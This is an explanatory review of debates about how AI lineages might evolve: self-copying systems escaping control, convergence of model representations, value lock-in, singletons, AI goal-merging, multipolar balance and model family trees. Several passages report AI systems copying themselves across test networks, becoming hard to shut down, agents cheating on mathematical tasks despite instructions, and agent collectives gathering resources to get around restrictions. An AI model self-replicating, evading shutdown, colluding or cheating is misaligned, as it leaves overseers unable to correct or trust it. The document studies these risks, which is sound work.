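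He also doubts that breeding for intelligence makes a system harder to control. Chess programs have improved for decades and now far outplay grandmasters, yet they are as easy to switch off as ever. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes software and talks to people can use its intelligence on the computers and people that are supposed to control it.

Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves as a sign that the danger was near. Boudry had earlier pointed out that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas AI systems have only ever been domesticated. Müller and colleagues agreed about the history but said their comparison with COVID-19 concerned prevention, because people had known how new animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more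 strictly.

The two sides also disagree about precaution. Boudry complains that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He still accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment.

### Computer viruses as a precedent

Boudry thinks it plausible that self-copying AI systems will eventually get loose, by accident or because someone releases them. He also accepts that attempts to delete them would favour those that are hardest to delete. But he expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, citing computer viruses as his main precedent. A new virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it and update their software. This has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome.

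The precedent of computer viruses is weaker than it looks. Boudry and Friederich themselves class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because the viruses copy themselves without variation. Some do alter their own code, as Boudry mentions, but human programmers have created most new kinds. The record therefore shows that defenders can keep up with human attackers, but it is much weaker evidence that they could keep up with a lineage that improves by itself.

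AI models are also large and need a lot of computing power, a handicap that viruses don't have. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that medium-sized models have copied themselves across a simplified test network, but could not yet complete the whole process reliably. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought Anthropic's warning was somewhat exaggerated. Other experts took it more seriously, partly because a system spread over many devices would have no central off switch.

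Boudry adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Humans drove many large animals to extinction, but he argues that those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas escaped AI systems would face capable, domesticated ones working for people. This defence works only if the domesticated systems keep working for people and remain as capable as the escaped ones. Even if it succeeds, people could have to maintain it permanently. They have fought diseases for centuries, and smallpox is the only human disease they have eradicated.

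### How people would know that they had lost control

Both sides distinguish breeding from blind evolution and agree that blind evolution of AI systems would be dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction under complete, centralised human control. The two sides disagree about how close the danger is and how far people can trust breeding.

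If unauthorised copies of an AI system kept producing further copies despite serious efforts to delete them, people would have lost control of that lineage's reproduction. A single escaped copy would not be enough to show this, just as a herd is still domesticated when one cow breaks through a fence. To find out whether natural selection had also taken over, investigators could collect copies at intervals and compare their weights, code and instructions. They would look for changes that passed from one copy to the next, and for versions that became more common because they were harder to remove.

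Open-weight models are not yet feral lineages, which would keep spreading even if everyone lost interest in them. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, but it spreads only because people decide to download, modify and run it.

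## The view that AI systems will end up alike or united

Hendrycks, Müller and colleagues, and Boudry disagree about who will control the evolution of AI, but they all expect it to produce many kinds of system. Other writers doubt that this variety would last. AI systems might all learn the same picture of the world, or a powerful institution might preserve one set of values and suppress others. One system might overpower the rest, or several might agree to pursue a joint goal. These outcomes are different, since AI systems with the same picture of the world could still fight each other, and a single AI government could rule thousands of different systems.

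### Learning the same picture of the world

A neural network turns each input, such as a photo or a sentence, into a list of numbers called a representation. Similar inputs usually get similar numbers, so a model's representations form a kind of map on which related things lie close together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these maps become more alike as models improve, even if one model learns only from pictures and another only from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

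Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect AI models to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for a model that has to do many tasks than for one that does only a few. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation. Training also favours simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

Colours are a good example. Some models learn which colour words occur near each other in text, and others learn which colours occur together in photos. Both arrange the colours in roughly the way people perceive them. Huh and colleagues show mathematically how this can happen. For one common type of training, the best representation makes the similarity of two things, a and b, equal to the following quantity, plus a constant:

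log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

Here P(a) is how often a occurs, and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. If pictures and text record the same events, these probabilities are the same for both, and so are the maps. But the proof requires every event to have exactly one picture and one description. Real pictures and text do not match one to one. For example, a picture cannot easily convey the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech."

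To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model placed closest to it. They did the same for the captions with a language model and counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models produced more matches, but the average share of matches reached only 0.16, or fewer than two out of ten. Random choices would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a strong or weak result.

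Later tests support a narrower version of the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large models can look alike merely because they are large. Longer lists of numbers produce more accidental similarity, and models with more layers give researchers more chances to find a good match. The team therefore shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, and counted only similarity above the level this produced. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and one common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed at about 0.85.

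*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that better models also share more of the links that connect the whole map, but the distances match much less well. Two road maps could similarly show the same towns as neighbours but give different distances between them.

The likeness also fades in finer comparisons. In a small collection, the closest match to a photo of a car may be the only other car. Among millions of images, a vision model finds a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 images to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the similarity score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, stayed far more alike. On tests of reasoning and knowledge,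 recent language models also did not continue the upward trend that Huh and colleagues had reported.

AI systems that do very different work may have even less in common. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that must be good at many tasks. They note that a program that predicts protein structures may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) studied specialised models of electrical brain recordings and found that the better ones were more like each other, but not consistently more like vision models. Phillip Isola, who helped develop the hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that half the field thinks it is obvious and half thinks it is obviously wrong.

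If their internal representations are similar enough, AI systems from separate lineages might be able to communicate without a shared code. *Representing Beauty* (2025) mentions an experiment in which researchers translated representations between models without any matched examples to learn from. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings.

Even if AI systems came to share exactly the same picture of the world, they could still conflict because they could have different goals. The medical assistant and the stock trader built from Qwen2.5, for example, started with identical weights, but training then rewarded them for different things.

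The goals of AI systems might converge too. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers whether many disagreements about values are really disagreements about facts, which better science could settle. There may also be moral truths that any careful reasoner would eventually discover, just as they could discover the laws of physics. But even a system that knew such truths might not act on them, especially if its rivals gained by ignoring them.

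### Preserving one set of values

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI could keep an institution's values unchanged for millions of years. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

The argument starts with how much a stored digital mind could preserve. Such a mind could answer questions about a dilemma that a new technology had created, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible. The founders of an institution could explain their values to an AI system at length, test it on hard cases and then store it. If it became possible to simulate human brains, the founders could store copies of their own minds instead.

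Storing data exactly is the easiest part. A computer can keep several copies of a file and, wherever they differ, use the version that most of them contain. If each copy had a 1% chance of an error in a particular bit, the majority of three copies would be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the institution would also need to keep the copies far enough apart that one earthquake could not destroy them all.

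But perfect storage does not stop a working AI system from changing. The system has to learn in order to act in the world, and what it learns may alter its values even if the computer never makes an error. Forethought's solution is to keep the original and start a fresh copy for each important decision. The institution would tell this copy only what it needed to know. It could also give several copies the same evidence in different orders and compare their answers to see whether the order had influenced them. AI systems with routine jobs would regularly return to an earlier, well-tested state.

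An institution set up to ban weapons of mass destruction might have to decide, 300 years later, whether a new kind of self-copying machine counts as one. The stored judge might have to learn three centuries of science before answering, and that learning could change how it understood the ban. Forethought suggests that a very cautious institution could avoid such questions by halting philosophy, or even technological progress. This might well work, but few founders would want to preserve their values that way.

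The institution would also need protection from its enemies. Past regimes fell because foreign armies defeated them, their leaders died, or their own soldiers turned against them. Nazi Germany, which Hitler meant to last a thousand years, lasted twelve. Forethought imagines an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power and runs on AI systems that share its goals. These systems would not age or rebel, and there could be enough of them to watch anyone who might build a rival institution or a weapon of mass destruction. The founders could first make the institution stable for a few decades, then use that time to make it more stable.

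Forethought considers the arguments about storage and defence solid. It is less sure that developers could give AI systems the intended values, or that the systems would keep them. It claims that such an institution is feasible but says little about how likely anyone is to build one.

Preserving values does not in itself reduce variety, since a hundred lineages that each preserved their own values perfectly would differ permanently. One of Forethought's own examples of lock-in is a future in which independent groups settle different parts of space and can never again coordinate. Variety in values would disappear only if one institution could impose its values on everyone else. Even then, that institution might preserve only a few basic rules, such as democratic voting, and leave AI systems free to differ in other ways.

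### One system pulls ahead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" in a 2005 article. He defined it as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system.

The usual argument for an AI singleton is that a system able to improve itself could turn a small lead into a large one and then stop others from catching up. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, worked out how large the lead would have to be. In their model, the leading system attacks as soon as it can, and a rival survives only if its defence is ready by then. The leader wins if:

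attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the rival lags 60 days behind the leader and needs 3 days to prepare a defence, while the leader needs 6 days to prepare an attack. The leader wins easily. If the lag is 15 days instead and the attack takes 30, the rival has its defence ready after 18 days and survives.

More competition between developers would shorten the lag and make a single winner less likely. The balance between attack and defence is harder to predict. If a hacker and a defender each find one flaw in a computer system, they will probably find different ones, so the hacker can still get in. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws can reverse this advantage. The model assumes that the leader wants to disable every rival and that a successful attack is permanent, so it may overstate how often one system would end up alone.

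A country could pull ahead too. Assadi notes that Britain's share of the world economy rose from about 1% to about 15% with the industrial revolution, and that a similar acceleration might take a country that has 15% today to 95%. But several countries could speed up at about the same time, and a poorer country can still deter a richer one. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

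An essay in the magazine Palladium argues that no singleton could stay united. Armies, intelligence agencies and large cities have their own interests even when they share ultimate values, and they cooperate best against an outside enemy, which a singleton would not have. Copies of one AI system could also diverge if they ran in different data centres and learned different things. Selection might then resume inside the singleton, because a department that won more computing power could run more copies of itself.

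The essay's other evidence is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's failed search, over about twenty years, for a mathematical design for an AI agent that would provably keep its values and stay united. One idea was that each of two agents could read the other's source code and prove that the other would cooperate. But results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a consistent formal system can prove about itself, and the researchers never found a design that got around such limits.

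This evidence is weaker than the essay suggests, since a singleton could last a long time without a mathematical guarantee. Some states have held together for centuries even though their officials had careers, families and regional loyalties, which AI systems need not have. The objection is therefore more convincing over millions of years than over three hundred years.

A singleton could also contain many different kinds of AI systems. It would have to prevent challenges to its rule, but it would have no obvious reason to make AI doctors resemble AI traders.

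### Merging goals

AI systems might also unite without a fight. Suppose that two equally powerful systems, A and B, want the same resources for different purposes. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the fight destroys a fifth of the resources. Each can therefore expect to get 40% of the original amount on average, but a peaceful split would give each of them 50%. Instead of dividing the resources, they could also build a joint successor with the goal:

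U = ½ U_A + ½ U_B

Here U_A and U_B measure how well an outcome satisfies each system's goals. A stronger system could demand more than half. People would have little say in the bargain if they had little power left. People already combine two models' weights, but this combines the models' skills without any bargaining over goals.

Rational parties sometimes fail to reach a deal that would benefit them all. One reason, Assadi explains, is that they have different information about who would win a fight, and a party can weaken itself by proving its strength. For example, the United States might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack without helping an enemy plan one. Another reason is that they cannot commit to keeping a deal. If a country gets 60% of a disputed territory because it would probably win a war, the extra land makes it stronger, and it may come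 back for the rest.

AI could help with both problems. Systems that could read each other's code might be able to verify each other's strength and intentions. Rivals could also jointly build a "treaty bot", a robot that enforces their agreement. Forethought describes a larger version, in which groups with different values design AI systems to pursue a compromise and give them enough military power to enforce it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and expects that sufficiently intelligent AI systems could act as a single agent even if people tried to play them off against each other.

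Assadi is not fully convinced by the case for merger. If future systems resemble today's, their "code" may be no easier for them to understand or change than our brains are for us. A joint project also gives each side a chance to cheat. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write software for nuclear disarmament inspections that looked honest but contained a hidden trick. The winning program could confirm that an object was a nuclear weapon when it held only a tiny amount of nuclear material, so a country could get credit for dismantling a fake and keep the real weapon. Better ways of inspecting AI systems would make mergers easier, but AI may also get better at deception. The case for merger comes from bargaining theory, not experiments with AI systems.

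Systems that merged some of their goals could still differ in other ways, as subjects of a singleton could. Two lineages might agree never to attack each other and to share computing power, but continue to do different work for different customers.

### What could end evolutionary competition

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen, which is close to what Hendrycks fears. The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer.

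Assadi thinks people could avoid an evolutionary future through a world government, strong cooperation between many parties, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. A world government could ban a dangerous kind of AI even if that AI gave its users an economic or military advantage. No such government has ever existed. Even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time that life on Earth has left, though this is not an objection on a scale of centuries. The risk of tyranny is a more serious objection, because a worldwide totalitarian state would have no freer or richer neighbours to expose its failures.

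Cooperation can work without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed to limit the number of fishing licences. They divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved over by one spot each day. They enforced these rules themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But AI systems are easier to copy and hide than fishing boats, so an agreement to stop AI competition would need much better ways to catch cheats.

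Assadi also offers a way to estimate the risk. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three safeguards are missing, and humanity does not die out first, then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who put these probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to accept at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi gives no estimates, but concludes that only someone very confident in at least one of the safeguards can dismiss the possibility.

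A strong defensive advantage would free groups from competition without making them alike or uniting them. Some Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean still live by hunting and gathering, perhaps because farmers could not reach the islands until ocean navigation improved. AI lineages with equally good defences could stay different for as long as those defences held, keeping goals and habits that would lose in open competition.

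## The view that many different AI systems can coexist and balance one another

Strong defences can keep AI lineages different. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in January 2026 that fierce competition could too, and that it could even lead the lineages to evolve cooperative values much like ours. Millidge calls a future with one dominant AI "monotheism" and one with many AI systems of roughly comparable power "polytheism".

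### Why competition may have no single winner

The sea contains a huge variety of plankton species, even though they face some of the harshest competition in nature. They all live on the same sunlight and drift in water that is much the same everywhere. Millidge gives several reasons why the best species have not displaced the others, and thinks these reasons would apply to AI systems too.

One reason to expect many AI systems to coexist is that training has diminishing returns. Each equal improvement in how well a language model predicts text has required roughly doubling the resources used for training, so a leader needs more and more resources to extend its lead. Millidge calls this evidence circumstantial, and a series of better training methods would weaken it.

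Organisms have limited energy, so a tree that puts more into its trunk has less left for seeds. Similarly, an AI system that uses its computing power for weather forecasts cannot use that power for trading. Specialists can therefore outperform generalists at the tasks they specialize in. Each new kind of system also creates niches for others, as parasites did in Tierra, a simulation of evolving computer programs.

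The last reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait's success depends on how common it is. Variety survives if a kind does worse as it spreads, because rivals adapt to it or because its members compete for the same opportunities. Suppose that some AI agents, type A, exploit a pattern in share prices, while type B agents do routine work for a steady fee. Each B agent gets 2 successors. The number for each A agent is:

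3 − 2p

Here p is A's share of the population. Each agent's profit falls as more agents exploit the pattern. If 10% of agents are type A, each gets 2.8 successors, and A's share rises to 13.5% in the next generation. If 90% are type A, each gets only 1.2, and A's share falls to 84%. After ten generations, the share is about 45% in the first case and 53% in the second, and both populations are moving toward an even split.

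But if the formula were 3 − 0.5p, each A agent would always get at least 2.5 successors, and type B would die out. Crowding preserves variety only if it can eliminate the leader's whole advantage, and nobody has measured whether it would among AI systems. Millidge also points out that sharing weights might make AI systems more alike.

Rivals can also act together against a leader. In strategy games such as Civilization, the largest empire tends to grow fastest, but human players usually form an alliance against it. Suppose a leading AI system has 30% of the world's computing power and seven rivals have 10% each. The leader is three times as strong as any one of them but weaker than all seven together. If its resources grow by 20% a year and theirs by 10%, it will take almost ten years to become stronger than all seven combined. If growth were much faster, the rivals might not have time to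 form an alliance.

Even a stable balance may not last for centuries. Millidge accepts that a singleton would probably be permanent once it existed, so the chance that one has appeared can only grow over time. If the chance of one appearing were one in a thousand each year, the cumulative chance would be about 26% after 300 years and 95% after 3,000.

### How competition could produce cooperative values

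Hendrycks fears that competition would strip every AI system of all aims except its own survival and spread, in which case variety would be worth little. Millidge replies that human values came from harsh competition. Groups whose members help one another usually beat individuals who act alone, and affection and loyalty hold such groups together. Anger is also useful, since it leads people to punish cheats. Societies then turned these instincts into ideas such as justice and duty, which language models have learned about from human writing.

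Millidge lists six conditions for cooperative values to evolve. AI might break any of them:

| Condition | Why it helps | How AI might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One system becomes stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Both sides profit from a deal | Systems obsessed with a single goal have little to offer each other |
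| Punishment of defection | Cheating stops paying | Perfect monitoring makes cheating impossible, so values that guard against it fade |
| Memory and reputation | Agents behave better if they expect to meet again | Cheats return as fresh copies under new names |
| Communication | Agents can make plans and agreements | Systems that share their thoughts directly may merge |
| Limited computation | Simple rules such as "do not steal" save effort | A system that can calculate when stealing pays needs no such rule |

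Reputation matters because an agent can often gain in the short run by cheating. Suppose that two agents earn 3 points each from a deal if both are honest and 1 point each if both cheat, while an agent that cheats an honest partner earns 5. Cheating earns more in a single deal, but if the victim would never be honest with the cheat again, honesty earns more over time as long as the chance of another deal is always above 50%. AI systems could remember past deals far better than people do, but this would help only if they could tell whom they were dealing with.

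Punishment is already a weak point when AI systems police one another. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents, all running on its Gemini model. The agents were told not to cheat, but 14% did, and about a quarter of the agents reported the cheating. The honest agents could not penalise the cheats, according to Pplware's *IA da Google aprendeu a fazer batota ao resolver problemas matemáticos*.

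AI systems that cooperate very closely could also merge into a singleton, although Millidge notes that the speed of light would limit how fast a very large mind could think.

### Where a balance would leave people

AI systems could balance one another without protecting people. Millidge thinks alliances between rival states were the main thing that stopped any one power from dominating Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. But between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves, partly to preserve the balance of power between them. None of the three came to dominate the others, but Poland was not an independent state again for more than a century.

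Millidge's condition of roughly equal power may leave people unprotected, since they may be much weaker than future AI systems. Human kindness evolved among humans and has done little for most farmed chickens. Millidge also says strategy games often end in a permanent war between two evenly matched alliances, which would be bad for bystanders even if neither side ever won.

Millidge admits having no good answers, but suggests making as many AI systems as possible care about people, even if imperfectly and in different ways. If their values overlapped enough, most of them would have a reason to stop the few that threatened people, much as societies contain criminals. This would work only if defence kept up with attack, since otherwise a single hostile system could do enormous damage. People would also have to keep working to ensure that AI systems cared about them, because competition might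 favour systems that spend nothing on human welfare.

A world with many AI systems has one clear advantage over a world with a single dominant one, because people would get more than one chance to make AI safe. If an early system turned out badly but could not take over, its developers could learn from the failure and build a better successor.

### Teams that think differently

People might also want varied AI systems for their own purposes. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that teams of AI agents that think differently from one another are more likely to produce great scientific advances than one superintelligent model. They expect such teams to search more widely and take longer to abandon unpopular ideas. Some members could also be cautious while others took risks, and a single researcher would find it hard to do both.

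They rely partly on a 2004 proof by Lu Hong and Scott Page that, under certain conditions, a varied group of problem solvers will do better than a group of the best individual ones. Suppose an AI model tries to improve a battery by changing one ingredient at a time, and stops when no single change helps. Another model that changes two ingredients at once may then find an improvement, after which the first model can continue. A copy of the first model would have stopped at the same point.

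Hong and Page's proof requires the solvers to agree on which solutions are better. AI systems with different goals might not agree, so the result supports variety in methods more than variety in values.

The history of stomach ulcers shows how early agreement can mislead. Doctors disagreed over whether excess acid or bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them almost stopped. A few dissenters continued to pursue the idea, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published strong evidence for it. But most people who reject a scientific consensus turn out to be wrong, so a team that funds many of them pays for many failures. Singer and Garzino Demo think AI makes such failures much cheaper, because many agents can test unlikely ideas at the same time.

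They give a similar answer to critics who say that an AI model trained on nineteenth-century evidence would have dismissed powered flight. The Wright brothers succeeded while most other researchers remained cautious, and an AI team could let a few of its members take similar risks.

A team needs variety as well as numbers to get these benefits. Copies of one model can give different answers if their settings add randomness, or if one copy has instructions to think like an economist and another like a political theorist. But the copies still share any gaps in their training data. Many current models also contain components known as "experts", which process different parts of an input. Developers train these components together towards one objective, so they tend to share blind spots. Singer and Garzino Demo therefore see the deepest variety in models with different training data and architectures.

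A good reason to preserve separate AI lineages is that one that had developed on its own for a century might notice an error that all the others had inherited. Varied AI monitors could also catch problems that identical ones would miss. But one company or a world government could maintain many lineages, so this benefit does not require a balance of power. Variety also will not necessarily arise by itself. Singer and Garzino Demo complain that developers currently compete to build the single model with the highest test scores.

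### Is a mixed population safer?

In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), a team led from King's College London, argue that nobody can guarantee that an advanced AI system will always act on human values and intentions (full alignment). They instead propose "agentic neurodivergence", a population of AI systems whose different goals lead them to restrain one another.

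The impossibility argument draws on the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine whether every possible program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect safety checker, which could tell whether any given AI system would ever do harm. They could take any calculation, add an instruction to do something harmful when it finished, and run the checker on the result. The checker would show whether the calculation ever stops, which contradicts Turing's proof. A perfect checker for all AI systems therefore cannot exist.

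The lack of a perfect checker for AI systems does not mean that all of them will be misaligned. Engineers can prove that some particular programs are safe, especially programs designed to be easy to check, and they can limit what an unpredictable system can access. The same mathematics means that no one could write a perfect checker for a mixed population of AI systems either, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove whether its members will eventually converge.

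One argument for variety is that the chance of all agents becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of five agents has an independent 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all of them do is one in 100,000. But the chance that at least one does is 41%, and with twenty agents it is 88%. More agents make people safer only if the harmless ones can stop the harmful ones. Independence is also a strong assumption. If there is a 2% chance that all twenty agents have inherited the same dangerous flaw, adding more agents with the same ancestry will not reduce that chance.

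The team ran narrower experiments, in which commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5, debated topics such as how to stop the exploitation of nature, even if that required radical changes to civilisation. A human participant tried to provoke them into extreme positions. In a second set of debates, between open models, two of the models did the provoking. The researchers used the meaning, tone and complexity of the comments to detect changes of opinion. The commercial models' comments formed at most five clusters of similar opinions, while the open models' formed more than twelve.

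King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) presents the open models' flexibility as a strength. Commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions, but the same rigidity would make them hard to correct if they were already misaligned. But flexible models are easier to corrupt, and two open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the provocateurs in the debates. The comparison was also uneven, because the commercial models faced one human provocateur and the open models faced two AI ones. None of the chatbots controlled money, machines or anything else of value, so the debates do not show that varied AI systems would stop a dangerous one.

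*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is also sceptical about perfect alignment but is less hopeful about interaction between AI systems. It warns that even well-aligned systems can do harm together through competition and feedback loops. For example, if many trading systems each follow a sensible rule to sell when prices fall, they can turn a small fall into a crash.

### Societies of agents

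Variety may also exist inside what looks like a single AI system. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, that AGI may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. They point out that earlier major advances in the history of life, such as the evolution of multicellular bodies and human culture, were also social.

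Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes the remark that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because it temporarily combines several models, memories and tools. On this view, much of a society's intelligence lies in the rules and procedures that connect its members, and a well-organised group can often beat a nominally smarter model. A hospital might use one model to read scans, another to choose drugs and a third to check the first two.

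The essay is about where intelligence comes from and gives little reassurance about safety. Five other Google DeepMind researchers use the name "Patchwork AGI" for a general intelligence made of many specialised agents. According to the Russian article *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), they warn that nobody can reliably predict such a system's behaviour from the properties of its parts. Its agents might work together to gather resources or get around restrictions. The researchers also say there is no convincing evidence yet of a collective with the breadth of general intelligence.

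Neely, who advises companies on AI, worries about who is responsible for what a group of agents does. A regulator cannot easily inspect a group whose members keep changing, so Neely wants a named person to answer for the whole system.

The comparison with bodies also fits a single unified system better than a balance among separate ones. An animal's cells do very different jobs, but they share the same genes, and most no longer reproduce independently. A cell that starts multiplying independently again can cause cancer. A society of AI agents could similarly contain thousands of specialists and still act as one power.

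### How many people should share control of the future?

A few people might control all the AI systems, so the number of people who hold power matters as well as the number of systems. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the long-run future would go best if about ten thousand to a million people held power, assuming that any two of them differ as much as two people picked at random from today's population.

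A "near-best" future would achieve most of the possible value. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the view that only a narrow range of futures would qualify, so people would need to aim for one deliberately.

In the main model, powerholders bid for distant galaxies at an auction. A few of them, the "bodhisattvas", want to fill space with many kinds of flourishing beings. The name comes from Buddhism, where a bodhisattva seeks enlightenment for the sake of others. "Rivals" want the same galaxies for something incompatible, such as leaving them untouched. The remaining people are "easygoers", who care mainly about the Milky Way and its surroundings. Forethought assumes that the bodhisattvas are right about what is valuable and that twice the resources are worth twice as much. The fraction of possible value achieved is then:

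B / (B + R)

Here B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of rivals, and the value is close to zero if there are no bodhisattvas. Forethought also considers "destroyers". A single destroyer reduces the total to zero, for example by setting off a physical process that wrecks the universe. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival, and one in a million is a destroyer. The expected results are:

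| Powerholders | Value achieved without destroyers | Value achieved with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Adding people to a small group helps a lot, because the group probably doesn't contain a bodhisattva yet. In a large group, extra people do little good but may include a destroyer.

Nobody knows the true rates. Forethought multiplies rough guesses about people's commitment, reflection and moral starting points to estimate that between one in four and one in a million people are bodhisattvas. It guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million are destroyers. If one destroyer can ruin everything, which Forethought thinks rather unlikely, the best number across these ranges is about 10⁴. Otherwise, increasing the number keeps helping up to 10⁵ or 10⁶.

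A second model covers goods that everyone values a little. Each person's satisfaction is:

u = x + m × y

In this formula, x is spending on the person's own favourite aim, y is everyone's total spending on the shared good, and m is how much the person values the shared good compared with their favourite. If N people each agree to move one unit of spending to the shared good, each loses 1 and gains N × m. The deal is worthwhile when N is at least 1/m, which is a thousand people if m is 0.001. Forethought guesses that m is between one in a million and 1, so the benefits again grow with the number of people, up to about a million. These benefits also depend on a government or some other way to make very large deals.

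Powerholders may also think better if they have to argue with equals, since a lone dictator might hear only from flatterers, both human and AI. Most of this gain comes from having ten to a hundred powerholders instead of one. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who holds or looks for rare moral insights, which could make it worth sharing power among up to 10,000 people.

These numbers are closer to an illustration than a measurement, as Forethought acknowledges. Its best guess is that the ideal number is above the range, and the models leave out the unfairness of giving so few people control. The results are more convincing as an argument against a takeover by a handful of people, especially since the members of such a group would probably be much more alike than people picked at random.

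The models also leave open what would happen to everyone without power. Someone would have to enforce the results of an auction of galaxies, and people who owned nothing would depend on the goodwill of the owners.

Forethought's estimate is for people and does not directly apply to AI systems, because a million copies of one model would add far less moral diversity than a million different people. If 10,000 powerholders all relied on the same AI adviser to work out what they valued, their values might end up much less diverse than expected for a group of that size.

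## Whether today's AI systems are growing apart or more alike

Researchers have begun to measure how similar AI systems are, and the results depend on what they compare. The family trees of AI models keep branching. Yet models from rival companies often make the same mistakes, and the best models seem to share more mistakes than weaker ones do. Conduct varies far more. Some models almost never cheat on a task, while others cheat more often than not.

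### Family trees on Hugging Face

Anyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can tag it with the name of its parent model and the change made to the parent, such as fine-tuning, compression or a merge with another model. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees from the site's 1.86 million models. Some trees are nearly 40 generations deep. The tags are voluntary, so the trees leave out any relationship a developer did not report. Two sizes of the same Qwen model also appear as unrelated.

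Laufer and colleagues measured how similar related models are by counting the words in each model's tags and other listed details, giving rare words more weight. Two models with the same parent ("siblings") were more like each other than like the parent.

Random changes would have the opposite effect. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each child changes 20 of them at random. A child then shares 80 traits with its parent but only about 64 with a sibling, because the siblings mostly changed different traits. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if many of them make the same changes. For example, if 80% of children replace their parent's long description with the same short template, a child matches its parent on this trait 20% of the time, while two siblings match 68% of the time.

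Developers tend to make the same changes when they adapt a model. A derived model's licence differs from its parent's in 15% of cases and its task in 23%, mostly in a consistent direction. Licences become more permissive, even where this may break the parent's terms. Fine-tuned models list fewer languages and usually keep English. Their descriptions are about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of derived models have descriptions with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Derived models are therefore becoming less like their parents but in similar ways, probably because their developers serve the same market and use the same tools. This evidence covers only how the models are labelled, so it doesn't show whether their behaviour is changing in the same way.

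### Inheritance in behaviour

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, looked for similarities in what related models write. They gave 305 models the same 600 prompts from six standard tests, and another model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each model, they joined these lists and compressed them into one short list, which they call the model's DNA. It describes the model's behaviour, not the weights that a model derived from it would inherit.

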